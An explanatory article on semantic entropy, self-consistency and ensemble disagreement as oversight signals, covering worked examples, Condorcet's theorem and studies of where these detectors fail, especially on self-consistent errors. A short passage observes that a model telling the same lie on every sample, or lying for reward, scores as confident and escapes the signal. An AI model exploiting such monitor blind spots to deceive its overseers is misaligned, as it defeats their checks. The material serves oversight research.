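# Disagreement among model samples and ensembles as an oversight signal beyond factual questions

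## What are semantic entropy, self-consistency and ensemble disagreement?

Semantic entropy, self-consistency and ensemble disagreement measure how much language models' answers vary. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It normally picks each continuation partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers have mostly used this variation to guess which answers to factual questions are wrong. People who supervise AI systems would like to use it more widely as an oversight signal, which is a measurement that a human or automated supervisor uses to decide which outputs to check, block or escalate.

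Reviewers need a way to rank outputs because models now produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for a doubling of output with AI. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of its proposed code changes to AI, and each human reviewer had roughly twice as many changes to handle as before. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Developers did not have to undo more changes afterwards, so the study is evidence of a shortage of checking, but not that the shortage caused damage. AI reviewers can take some of the load, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on a survey and interviews, found no support for the idea that they solve the volume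 problem. Someone with a hundred outputs and time to check ten can rank them by how much the model's answers vary, which does not require knowing the right answers.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A sample is one complete answer drawn this way.

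Temperature, T, sets how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the chance of drawing that token is proportional to exp(z/T). If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.1. An overseer who turns the temperature down far enough will get ten identical answers to almost any question, so their agreement will tell the overseer nothing.

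In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers at a temperature of 1 to measure the spread. They drew another at 0.1 to represent the model's best answer, which they marked right or wrong. People outside the company that developed a model cannot always choose its temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, for instance, return an error if a user sets the temperature to a non-default value.

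### Self-consistency

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tried to improve accuracy on arithmetic and reasoning problems. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering and sampled many solutions to each problem. They then extracted the final answer from each solution (the text after "The answer is") and returned the most common one, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

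In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, once after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 when it took the most likely token at every step. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, through different reasoning. Voting over 40 samples raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Usually, 5 or 10 samples give most of the gain.

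An overseer cares more about the margin of the vote than about which answer wins. If six of ten samples end in the winning answer, self-consistency is 0.6. Wang and colleagues found that this share tracked accuracy closely on GSM8K, and suggested treating a low share as a sign of low confidence. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole solution, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions, so most of the useful information came from comparing samples.

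The count works only when final answers are easy to match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues noted that it could extend to open-ended text with a good test of whether two answers agree.

### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) supplied such a test. Entropy is a standard measure of spread. It is zero when all the probability sits on one outcome and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. Applying it directly to text is a problem because people can phrase one answer in many ways. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy over wordings is 0.94, the same as if the model had answered Paris, Rome and London with the same probabilities. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

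The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one implies the truth of the other.
3. Take each group's share p of the total probability and compute −Σ p ln p, the entropy of the shares. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a detailed answer can entail a vague one that doesn't entail it. Entailment also depends on the question. "Paris" implies nothing by itself, but in reply to a question about France's capital it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to make these comparisons and checked it by hand on 300 answers. It was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. If two answers each mean the same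 as a third, they also mean the same as each other, so each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group.

For the shares in step 3, Kuhn and colleagues added up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each group. Many commercial models do not reveal those. Farquhar and colleagues got similar results from a "discrete" version that just counts samples, and the arithmetic is then easy to do by hand. Imagine asking a model ten times for the capital of Australia and getting Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once:

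−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is 0 when all ten answers are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 10 or 2.30, when all ten differ. Self-consistency in the example is 0.6, and would stay 0.6 if the four dissenting samples had named four different cities. The entropy would rise to 1.23, because it also depends on how the minority answers are distributed.

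Ten answers of "Sydney" would also score 0, the most reassuring score possible, because the sum doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer that a model gives on every sample is a self-consistent error.

A score of 0 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that gives a different answer from its usual one 5% of the time will still produce ten matching samples about 60% of the time. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed that the discrete version gives values that are too low at typical sample sizes. They borrowed a correction from ecologists, who use the number of species seen only once in a survey to estimate how many it missed. In the Australian example, one of the ten answers appeared only once, so the simplest form of the correction raises the estimated number of meanings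 from 3 to 3.3.

Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. When one model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as 1998, Farquhar and colleagues' system counted the two as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, describes the opposite mistake, in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which of them encephalitis inflames. According to OATML, the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

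Longer texts need an extra step, since two biographies of the same person may differ only because one mentions family and the other mentions work. Farquhar and colleagues handled this by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions.

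### Committees and deep ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models, or of differently trained copies of one model, whose outputs are compared or combined. Using disagreement within an ensemble to direct human attention is a much older idea than language models. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky studied a learner that can request the correct label for any input from a teacher, with the aim of making as few requests as possible. They trained an even number of "students" on the same examples, each a rule picked at random from all the rules that fit those examples. They then looked for an input that half the students labelled positive and half negative, asked the teacher for the correct label, added the labelled input to the training set and repeated the process.

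Their simplest illustration is the high-low game. The teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1 and replies "higher" or "lower" to each guess. After a few guesses, the number must lie in a narrow interval. A random guess will probably fall outside that interval, where all the students already agree and the reply adds no information, so with random guesses the average error shrinks only in inverse proportion to their number. Guesses on which the students disagree fall inside the interval. With a very large committee, each reply halves the interval, a gain of one bit, so ten replies shrink it about a thousandfold. This result generously assumes that the students can represent the true rule.

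The members of a committee today usually differ in their random starting points, training settings or portions of data. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives one common score for their disagreement, vote entropy, which is the entropy of the shares of members that choose each label. This is the discrete semantic entropy formula with models in place of samples, so a committee of ten that splits 6, 3 and 1 again scores 0.90.

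Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, adapted the approach to modern neural networks. They recommended training five networks on the same data, starting each from different random weights and shuffling the examples, and averaging their predicted probabilities. They measured disagreement by adding up how far each network's probabilities were from that average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

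The average and the disagreement carry different information. Suppose two networks have to label a blurred photograph as a cat or a dog. If both give each label 50%, the average is 50–50 and the disagreement is zero. The picture is ambiguous, and both networks' predictions reflect that. If one network gives 100% to cat and the other 100% to dog, the average is still 50–50, but the disagreement is 1.39 nats, and at least one network has learned something wrong.

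Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their ensembles on unfamiliar inputs by training them on handwritten digits and then showing them letters. The ensembles were more uncertain about the letters than the digits, and adding networks increased their uncertainty about the letters further. The networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Several models or several samples

Sampling one model repeatedly measures a different kind of uncertainty from asking several models once each. Repeated samples come from a single set of learned weights, so they show how undecided that model is, but if it has firmly learned something false, more samples will only repeat it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses "aleatoric uncertainty" for the spread inherent in a model's own answers and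 "epistemic uncertainty" for doubt about whether it is the right model to trust. Elsewhere "aleatoric" usually refers to chance in the world, so it is a slightly awkward word for a model's indecision. Still, *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that, under the usual mathematical definition, semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric part of a model's uncertainty about meaning.

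To estimate the epistemic part, Hamidieh and colleagues score pairs of answers from 0 to 1 by how similar they are in meaning. Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between answers from the same model. Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between that model's answers and those of other models. Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty. If a model answers "Sydney" every time, its aleatoric uncertainty is 0. If three of four other models always answer "Canberra" and the fourth always answers "Sydney", the average similarity across models is 0.25, so total uncertainty is 0.75, all of it epistemic.

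This works only if the other models differ substantially. Slightly altered copies of one model mostly repeat its mistakes, which pushes the epistemic term towards zero even when the model is wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues used five models of similar size from different developers. Kuhn and colleagues expected an ensemble to improve on their single-model method, but didn't use one because of the cost of training several large models. Many developers now release models for anyone to run, so an overseer can build an ensemble from those instead of training one.

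### Scoring a signal: AUROC, selective prediction and coverage

Researchers usually evaluate these signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets three wrong. The wrong answers have semantic entropies of 1.23, 0.90 and 0, and the one with zero entropy is a self-consistent error. The seven right answers have entropies of 0.94, 0.33, 0.33 and four zeros. Of the 21 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in 13 and ties in four. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71.

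Selective prediction puts the score to work: the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or escalates to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it still answers. For the same ten questions:

| Rule for answering | Coverage | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Entropy below 1.0 | 90% | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Entropy below 0.5 | 70% | 1 of 7 (14%) |
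| Entropy of exactly 0 | 50% | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The strictest rule does worse than the one before it because it rejects two more correct answers and still accepts the self-consistent error, which no threshold on this score can filter out.

With a better score, declining some cases can greatly reduce the error rate. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) cut an image classifier's error rate from about 6.5% to 0.9% by letting it decline roughly a fifth of the images. Their method picks the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability. This guarantee requires examples that have known answers and come from the same source as the cases the system will later face, and an overseer of open-ended work may have neither the answers nor the matching examples.

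### Three things an overseer may want to know

Overseers may hope to use disagreement to detect when a model lacks the competence for a task, when a question has no settled answer, or when a model is not being honest. Each of these calls for a different response.

Disagreement among a model's answers most naturally suggests incompetence. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The model lacks a firm answer, so a person should look the fact up. But answers can also vary because many are acceptable. McCabe and colleagues built a small set of such questions, one of which has 722 correct kinds of answer, and a model could have high entropy on these without making a mistake. On contested questions of value, the spread might reflect a real division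 of opinion, and the overseer would then need someone with the authority to decide rather than a reference book.

Deception is output that leads someone to believe something the model represents as false, which distinguishes it from an honest mistake. It produces spread only if the false story changes between samples. A model that tells the same lie every time scores 0, as does a model that gives the same true answer every time.

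Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary", where arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. They excluded models that are consistently wrong because of bad training data, models that lie in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They present the method as progress on one portion of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the paper, Sebastian Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic ones, and that the method does not catch consistent mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues graded the signal on every wrong answer, including the consistent ones, so they regard their scores as a lower bound on how well it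 detects confabulations.

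## When is agreement evidence that an answer is right?

Agreement is evidence for an answer when right answers repeat more often than wrong ones. If two strangers separately report the same number plate, they probably both read it, because two people guessing would be unlikely to guess the same one. This inference requires that the question has a correct answer and that wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

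Mistakes are sometimes consistent. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) describes two kinds of low-scoring student. One chooses evenly among the wrong options and is guessing. The other keeps choosing one particular wrong option, and probably has a misconception that a teacher with an answer key could identify. An overseer without an answer key can still recognise the guesser, but can't tell a student with a firm misconception from one who knows the material.

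### A worked example

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions with five options each. It always answers 800 of them correctly. On 150, it picks each option with equal probability. On each of the other 50, a systematic error makes it give the same wrong answer every time. With one sample per question, it gets 830 right on average, 800 from the first group and 30 from random guesses.

Now the overseer draws five samples per question and accepts an answer only if all five match. The 800 known answers pass, and so do the 50 misconceptions. Five guesses match only once in 625 tries, so almost no guessed answers pass.

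| Samples that must all agree | Questions accepted, on average | Accuracy among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 83.00% |
| 2 | 880 | 91.59% |
| 3 | 856 | 93.60% |
| 5 | 850.24 | 94.10% |
| No limit | 850 | 94.12% |

The second sample brings most of the gain in accuracy. After five samples, more than 99% of the remaining errors are misconceptions. Further samples can only remove guesses, so they barely improve accuracy, which can't rise above 800/850, or about 94%.

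Expressing the same result as odds shows how strong the evidence from agreement is. Before any comparison, the odds that an answer is right are 83 to 17, or about 5 to 1. If the first answer is right, four more samples will all match it 96% of the time. If it is wrong, they will still all match it 30% of the time, almost entirely because of the misconceptions. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 96/30, a little over 3, and brings them to about 16 to 1. To get stronger evidence, the overseer has to reduce that 30%, which more samples from the same model can't do.

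The value of agreement depends heavily on how the model fails. If it guessed on all 200 questions it didn't know, five matching answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If it had misconceptions about all 200, every answer would pass the agreement check and accuracy would stay at 80%. The overseer could not tell from the samples how many of the unanimous answers were misconceptions, and would need to check them against a source other than the model.

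### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which is the scatter between attempts. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has bias but no variance, so stepping on it again won't reveal the fault.

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, worked out this division for self-consistency. Let p be the probability that the model gives a certain answer, and let c be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The overseer estimates p by counting how many of n samples give the answer, and treats the result as the model's confidence. Ideally it would equal c. The expected squared gap between them is:

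p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

As the overseer draws more samples, the variance, p(1 − p)/n, shrinks, but the squared bias, (p − c)², stays the same. Only the squared bias depends on c, the truth about the answer.

In the worked example, the right answer to a guessed question has p = 0.2. With five samples, the variance is 0.032 and the squared bias is 0.64, so most of the error is bias even on guessed questions. For a misconception, the wrong answer has p = 1 and c = 0, so the variance is 0 and the squared bias is 1, the largest possible value. Repeated sampling can detect guessed questions because the samples disagree, and if no answer has a high p, the model must often be wrong. It misses misconceptions because every sample gives the same wrong answer.

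### What one model's outputs cannot show

No detector that uses only one model's output distribution (the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers) can distinguish consistently correct answers from consistently wrong ones. In both cases, all the probability falls on one meaning, so any formula applied to the probabilities gives the same score. To tell the cases apart, the detector needs another input, such as a reference work, a second model, a record of the topics on which the model has been wrong before, or measurements from inside the network.

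The argument applies only to true and false answers that a model gives with equal confidence. If a model repeated its true answers 99% of the time and its false ones 95% of the time, enough samples would reveal the difference.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes a related argument about long answers. It compares the probability a model gives each candidate token with the probability from a stronger "oracle" model, and writes the disagreement as δ = log p(model) − log p(oracle). The average of δ² equals the square of the average disagreement plus the variance of the disagreement across candidate tokens. Chakrabarti calls this variance the risk. A detector that uses only the model's own probabilities can't calculate the risk, because it also depends on the oracle's. Such a detector can still be useful if the model's entropy rises and falls with the risk, as it does at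 the start of a fabrication.

Chakrabarti claims that entropy and the measures that use the oracle separate soon after a fabrication starts. Once a model has written something false, it continues as if it were true. A model that invents a university for someone might then confidently name the person's supervisor there. In the Qwen3 family of models, entropy fell by half within one token of a fabrication's start, while the measures that use the oracle took three to five tokens.

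To test how this affects detection, Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy on claims that an AI verifier with web search had marked as unsupported. The claims came from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than on those that began a run. In the largest model, it averaged 0.167 for follow-on fabrications and 0.255 for initial ones. Follow-on fabrications were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858).

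So the signal was weaker, but still present, where most of the unsupported claims were. Comparing two groups of unsupported claims doesn't show how many an overseer would miss, because that also depends on how true claims score. Chakrabarti does not present the test as a ranking of detectors. A separate experiment reduced the risk during generation and cut later unsupported claims by 35–74%, but it too relied on outside information, because the oracle had to run alongside the model.

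### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Language model researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in different ways. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) calls the spread in a model's answers epistemic if the model doesn't know the answer, and aleatoric if the question is ambiguous or has several good answers. Hamidieh and colleagues call both kinds of spread aleatoric, because both occur among one model's answers, and keep "epistemic" for doubt about the model itself. The spread in the worked example's 150 guesses is therefore epistemic under the first definition and aleatoric under the second.

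Hamidieh and colleagues' usage fits better with what an overseer can measure. They define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between a model's distribution and that of an ideal model. Drawing more samples from one model gives a more precise estimate of its own distribution, but can't reveal how far that distribution is from the ideal one.

Hamidieh and colleagues use a group of other models to approximate the ideal group, so their estimate misses any misconception that all the models they use share.

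### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting agreement is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently has the same probability p, greater than one half, of choosing correctly. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100%. If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

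When a model favors one wrong answer, majority voting lowers accuracy as sharply as it raises it when the model favors the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote of 101 samples then has only about a 2% chance of being right.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that people who never influence each other can still cast correlated votes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. In an example from Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene and every juror finds it convincing. The paper shows that adding jurors helps the group interpret the shared evidence as well as anyone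 could but doesn't improve the evidence, so the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Even a unanimous vote can justify only limited confidence. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, and that the evidence the jurors share points the right way 90% of the time in either case. A unanimous guilty vote then can't raise the probability of guilt above 90%, however large the jury, so a court that required 95% could never convict.

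Repeated samples fit this model very closely. The software draws each sample separately, so the samples are independent once the weights are fixed, and the weights correspond to the shared evidence. The 80/85 ceiling is the probability that the weights favor the right answer, given that they strongly favor some answer.

Asking different models removes some of the common influences. But developers train on overlapping text, so their models may still share mistakes, and the extent of this has to be measured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes become independent only when everything the voters have in common is held fixed. In some of the situations this defines, the common influences will mislead nearly everyone, so voters who are right more often than not overall will usually be wrong.

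### When disagreement equals error

The disagreement rate exactly equals the error rate under one condition. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds, then compared how often the two networks disagreed on new images with how often a network was wrong. If each network errs on 30% of images, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of images, when both make identical mistakes, to 60%, when they never err on the same image.

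In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, networks that differed only in their starting weights were wrong 33.7% of the time and disagreed 30.7% of the time. Networks that also trained on different halves of the data were wrong 33.6% of the time and disagreed 34.8% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates must be equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. An ensemble is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the images that 90% of the networks label "cat" and 10% label "dog", 90% are cats.

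- Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.
- On the cats, 10% of networks are wrong, and on the dogs, 90% are. The error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

The same calculation works for every other split, and also for two samples from one calibrated model.

The model in the worked example is not calibrated. Two of its samples disagree on 12% of questions, but its error rate is 17%. The misconceptions account for the five-point difference. Someone who took the disagreement rate for the error rate would overestimate the model's accuracy.

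Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the calibration condition makes the method circular. Checking whether a model is calibrated on new data requires the correct labels, and with those one could count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect calibration to hold on data similar to the training set. Kirsch and Gal found that even on such data, calibration got worse as disagreement rose. In their test of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was worse still on a dataset that included images from another source. An overseer would most want to estimate error from disagreement when disagreement is high or the data is unfamiliar, which is where they found calibration to be worse.

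Kirsch and Gal object mainly to the explanation. In their own experiments, error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. Jiang and colleagues also found that disagreement roughly equalled error across many changes of image style, but not for pre-trained networks that learned from photographs and then had to label cartoons. The two matched only on average, because images with more disagreement than error offset those with less. Disagreement may therefore give a fair estimate of a model's overall error rate without showing whether a particular answer is right.

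Whether language models are calibrated in this sense depends on their training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on maths and trivia questions, with 50 samples per question, and compared self-consistency with how often the most common answer was right. The two nearly always matched for base models, which have learned only to predict text, as long as the models answered directly. They argue that training tends to close any gap between the two, because a base model that agreed with itself 70% of the time on questions where it was right 60% of the time could improve its predictions by lowering its confidence.

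That pressure is absent when developers train a model to maximise a reward or match people's preferences, and the instruction-following models in the study were typically overconfident. Written-out reasoning also broke the match between agreement and accuracy, sometimes by making models underconfident. On school maths, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, even when only a weak plurality of samples gave it. The same 60% agreement can therefore correspond to quite different accuracy depending on the model and how it answers, so an overseer has to measure that accuracy on questions with known answers.

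### Questions with no correct answer

All these results assume that an answer can be right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems. Some judgments of taste may have no correct answer, and philosophers dispute whether moral judgments have one and what would make it correct. In other cases the question is unclear. For example, voters in a presidential election may disagree because some are asking who would best serve the public good and others who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

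When a question has no correct answer, there is no error rate or accuracy for agreement among samples to predict, and AUROC can't be calculated. The spread of a model's sampled answers still shows whether it has a settled response. If Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is right, a base model's spread should also partly reflect how much the writers of its training text disagreed on the question.

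An overseer can restore a standard of correctness by choosing one in advance, such as a developer's written rules for its models, the decision of an authorised committee or the majority view in a survey. The standard must exist before the vote and not depend on the result, but it can be a shared social one, because the theorems don't require moral truths that hold independently of people. Agreement can then be evidence that an answer meets the standard. The earlier limit still applies, because a model that consistently misreads the rules in the same way will still agree with itself.

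## Which factual errors do these signals catch, and which do they miss?

Semantic entropy catches many factual errors when a model's samples differ, but almost none when they agree. Its AUROC is usually between 0.7 and 0.8 on trivia and general-knowledge questions, and below 0.6 on questions that people commonly get wrong. Most of that gap probably comes from the share of errors on which the samples agree, which varies a lot between models and question sets.

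### The original result

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school maths problems. The models answered each question in one sentence. Some questions came with a passage containing the answer, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

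Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790. It stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. The alternatives did clearly worse:

- Entropy over wordings, without grouping by meaning, averaged 0.691.
- P(True) averaged 0.698. This method shows a model several of its own answers, asks whether the main one is true, and uses the probability of a yes as the score.
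- A classifier trained to predict mistakes from the model's hidden states averaged 0.687. Hidden states are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The classifier got worse when the test questions came from a different set from the training questions.

Farquhar and colleagues used the last comparison to argue that confabulations were a principal kind of error in these models. A classifier that reads hidden states could in principle also detect consistent errors, which semantic entropy can't, yet semantic entropy performed better. The argument depends on how good the classifier was, and it was trained on only 400 questions per set.

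On the 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies, the discrete version of semantic entropy also beat P(True), except that once an overseer had thrown out the most suspicious 20% of claims, those that P(True) kept were slightly more accurate. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller on more capable models.

### Later re-evaluations

A detector's score depends on how the researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many studies use ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and mark an answer wrong if the overlap is too low. A long correct answer shares only a small fraction of its words with a short reference, so it tends to count as wrong. A detector that only flags long answers will therefore score well.

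*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-marked the answers of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Three people also marked 200 of the answers, and GPT-4o mini agreed with them far more closely than ROUGE did. Under the new marking, some detectors lost much of their apparent accuracy. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model found its own words, fell from an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on one set of questions. Semantic entropy held up best. Its average AUROC over three question sets rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama and fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral.

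Answer length detected wrong answers almost as well as semantic entropy did, because wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, semantic entropy scored 0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral, while the average length of the sampled answers scored 0.721 and 0.713. An overseer considering semantic entropy should first check how much it improves on answer length alone.

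In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) evaluated 22 detection methods on 12 open models. On some widely used benchmarks, a baseline that only compared texts, with no access to the model's internals, scored almost perfectly. The wrong answers on such a benchmark must be recognisable from their wording, so a high score there is little evidence that a method can catch a model's own mistakes. When they controlled for this, most established methods performed near chance. The consistent exceptions were two classifiers trained on hidden states.

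Semantic entropy has scored somewhat lower on newer models than in the original study. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 0.70 on English questions and 0.72 on Chinese questions for Qwen3-8B, and 0.75 and 0.77 for a larger Baidu model.

### Reading the signal in one pass

Drawing ten answers to every question is expensive. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided most of the cost by predicting semantic entropy from hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that reads those states. They trained one as follows:

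1. Have the model answer a question, and save the hidden state at one layer and one token.
2. Sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and calculate their semantic entropy.
3. Repeat for many questions, then divide them into high and low entropy at the threshold that makes the scores within each group most alike.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the group from the hidden state.

Training the probe requires samples from the model but no correct answers, and using it takes a single pass through the model. The probe distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and questions. It did nearly as well when applied to the last token of the question, so an overseer could send a question to a person before the model starts to answer.

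To check that the probe was tracking uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although it was trained without passages. Some of the highest scores came from the life-science set, where a probe can do well just by recognising the question type, because many of the questions are yes-or-no and allow few different answers.

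These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on right and wrong labels when the questions were familiar. On unfamiliar question sets, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average than that of the label-trained probes. They performed worse than full sampling and, like full sampling, they miss self-consistent errors.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this blind spot directly. For each question, they took the answer a model gave at a temperature of 0. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. They then built separate test sets for the two, with equal numbers of errors and correct answers. Semantic entropy's AUROC on each was:

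| Model | Science questions: inconsistent errors | Science questions: self-consistent errors | Trivia: inconsistent errors | Trivia: self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, but it follows almost directly from the definition if every error has an entropy of zero. No correct answer can then have lower entropy, and a few will have higher entropy because the model's samples occasionally include a mistake. The AUROC is therefore half the share of correct answers that also have zero entropy, so an AUROC of 0.46 would mean that 92% of correct answers do.

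The results for other detectors are more informative, because self-consistent errors are not defined in a way that guarantees these detectors will fail. For Llama on the science questions, a score based on token probabilities fell from 0.82 on inconsistent errors to 0.63 on self-consistent ones. A probe on Llama's hidden states, trained on labelled answers from the same question set, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The hidden states therefore contain some evidence that a consistent answer is wrong, though less than for an inconsistent one. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the result on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

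Tan and colleagues also counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of their errors.

The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each type. With Llama's science figures, semantic entropy would score 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent, 0.67 if half were and 0.55 if four-fifths were. A model can therefore become more accurate while semantic entropy becomes worse at detecting its remaining errors.

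Sampling misses a wrong answer when every sample agrees on it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that the share of wrong answers that were unanimous ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Overseers also need to know what share of unanimous answers are wrong, because that is the risk they accept by trusting agreement. Ma and colleagues report that this share approaches half on some datasets.

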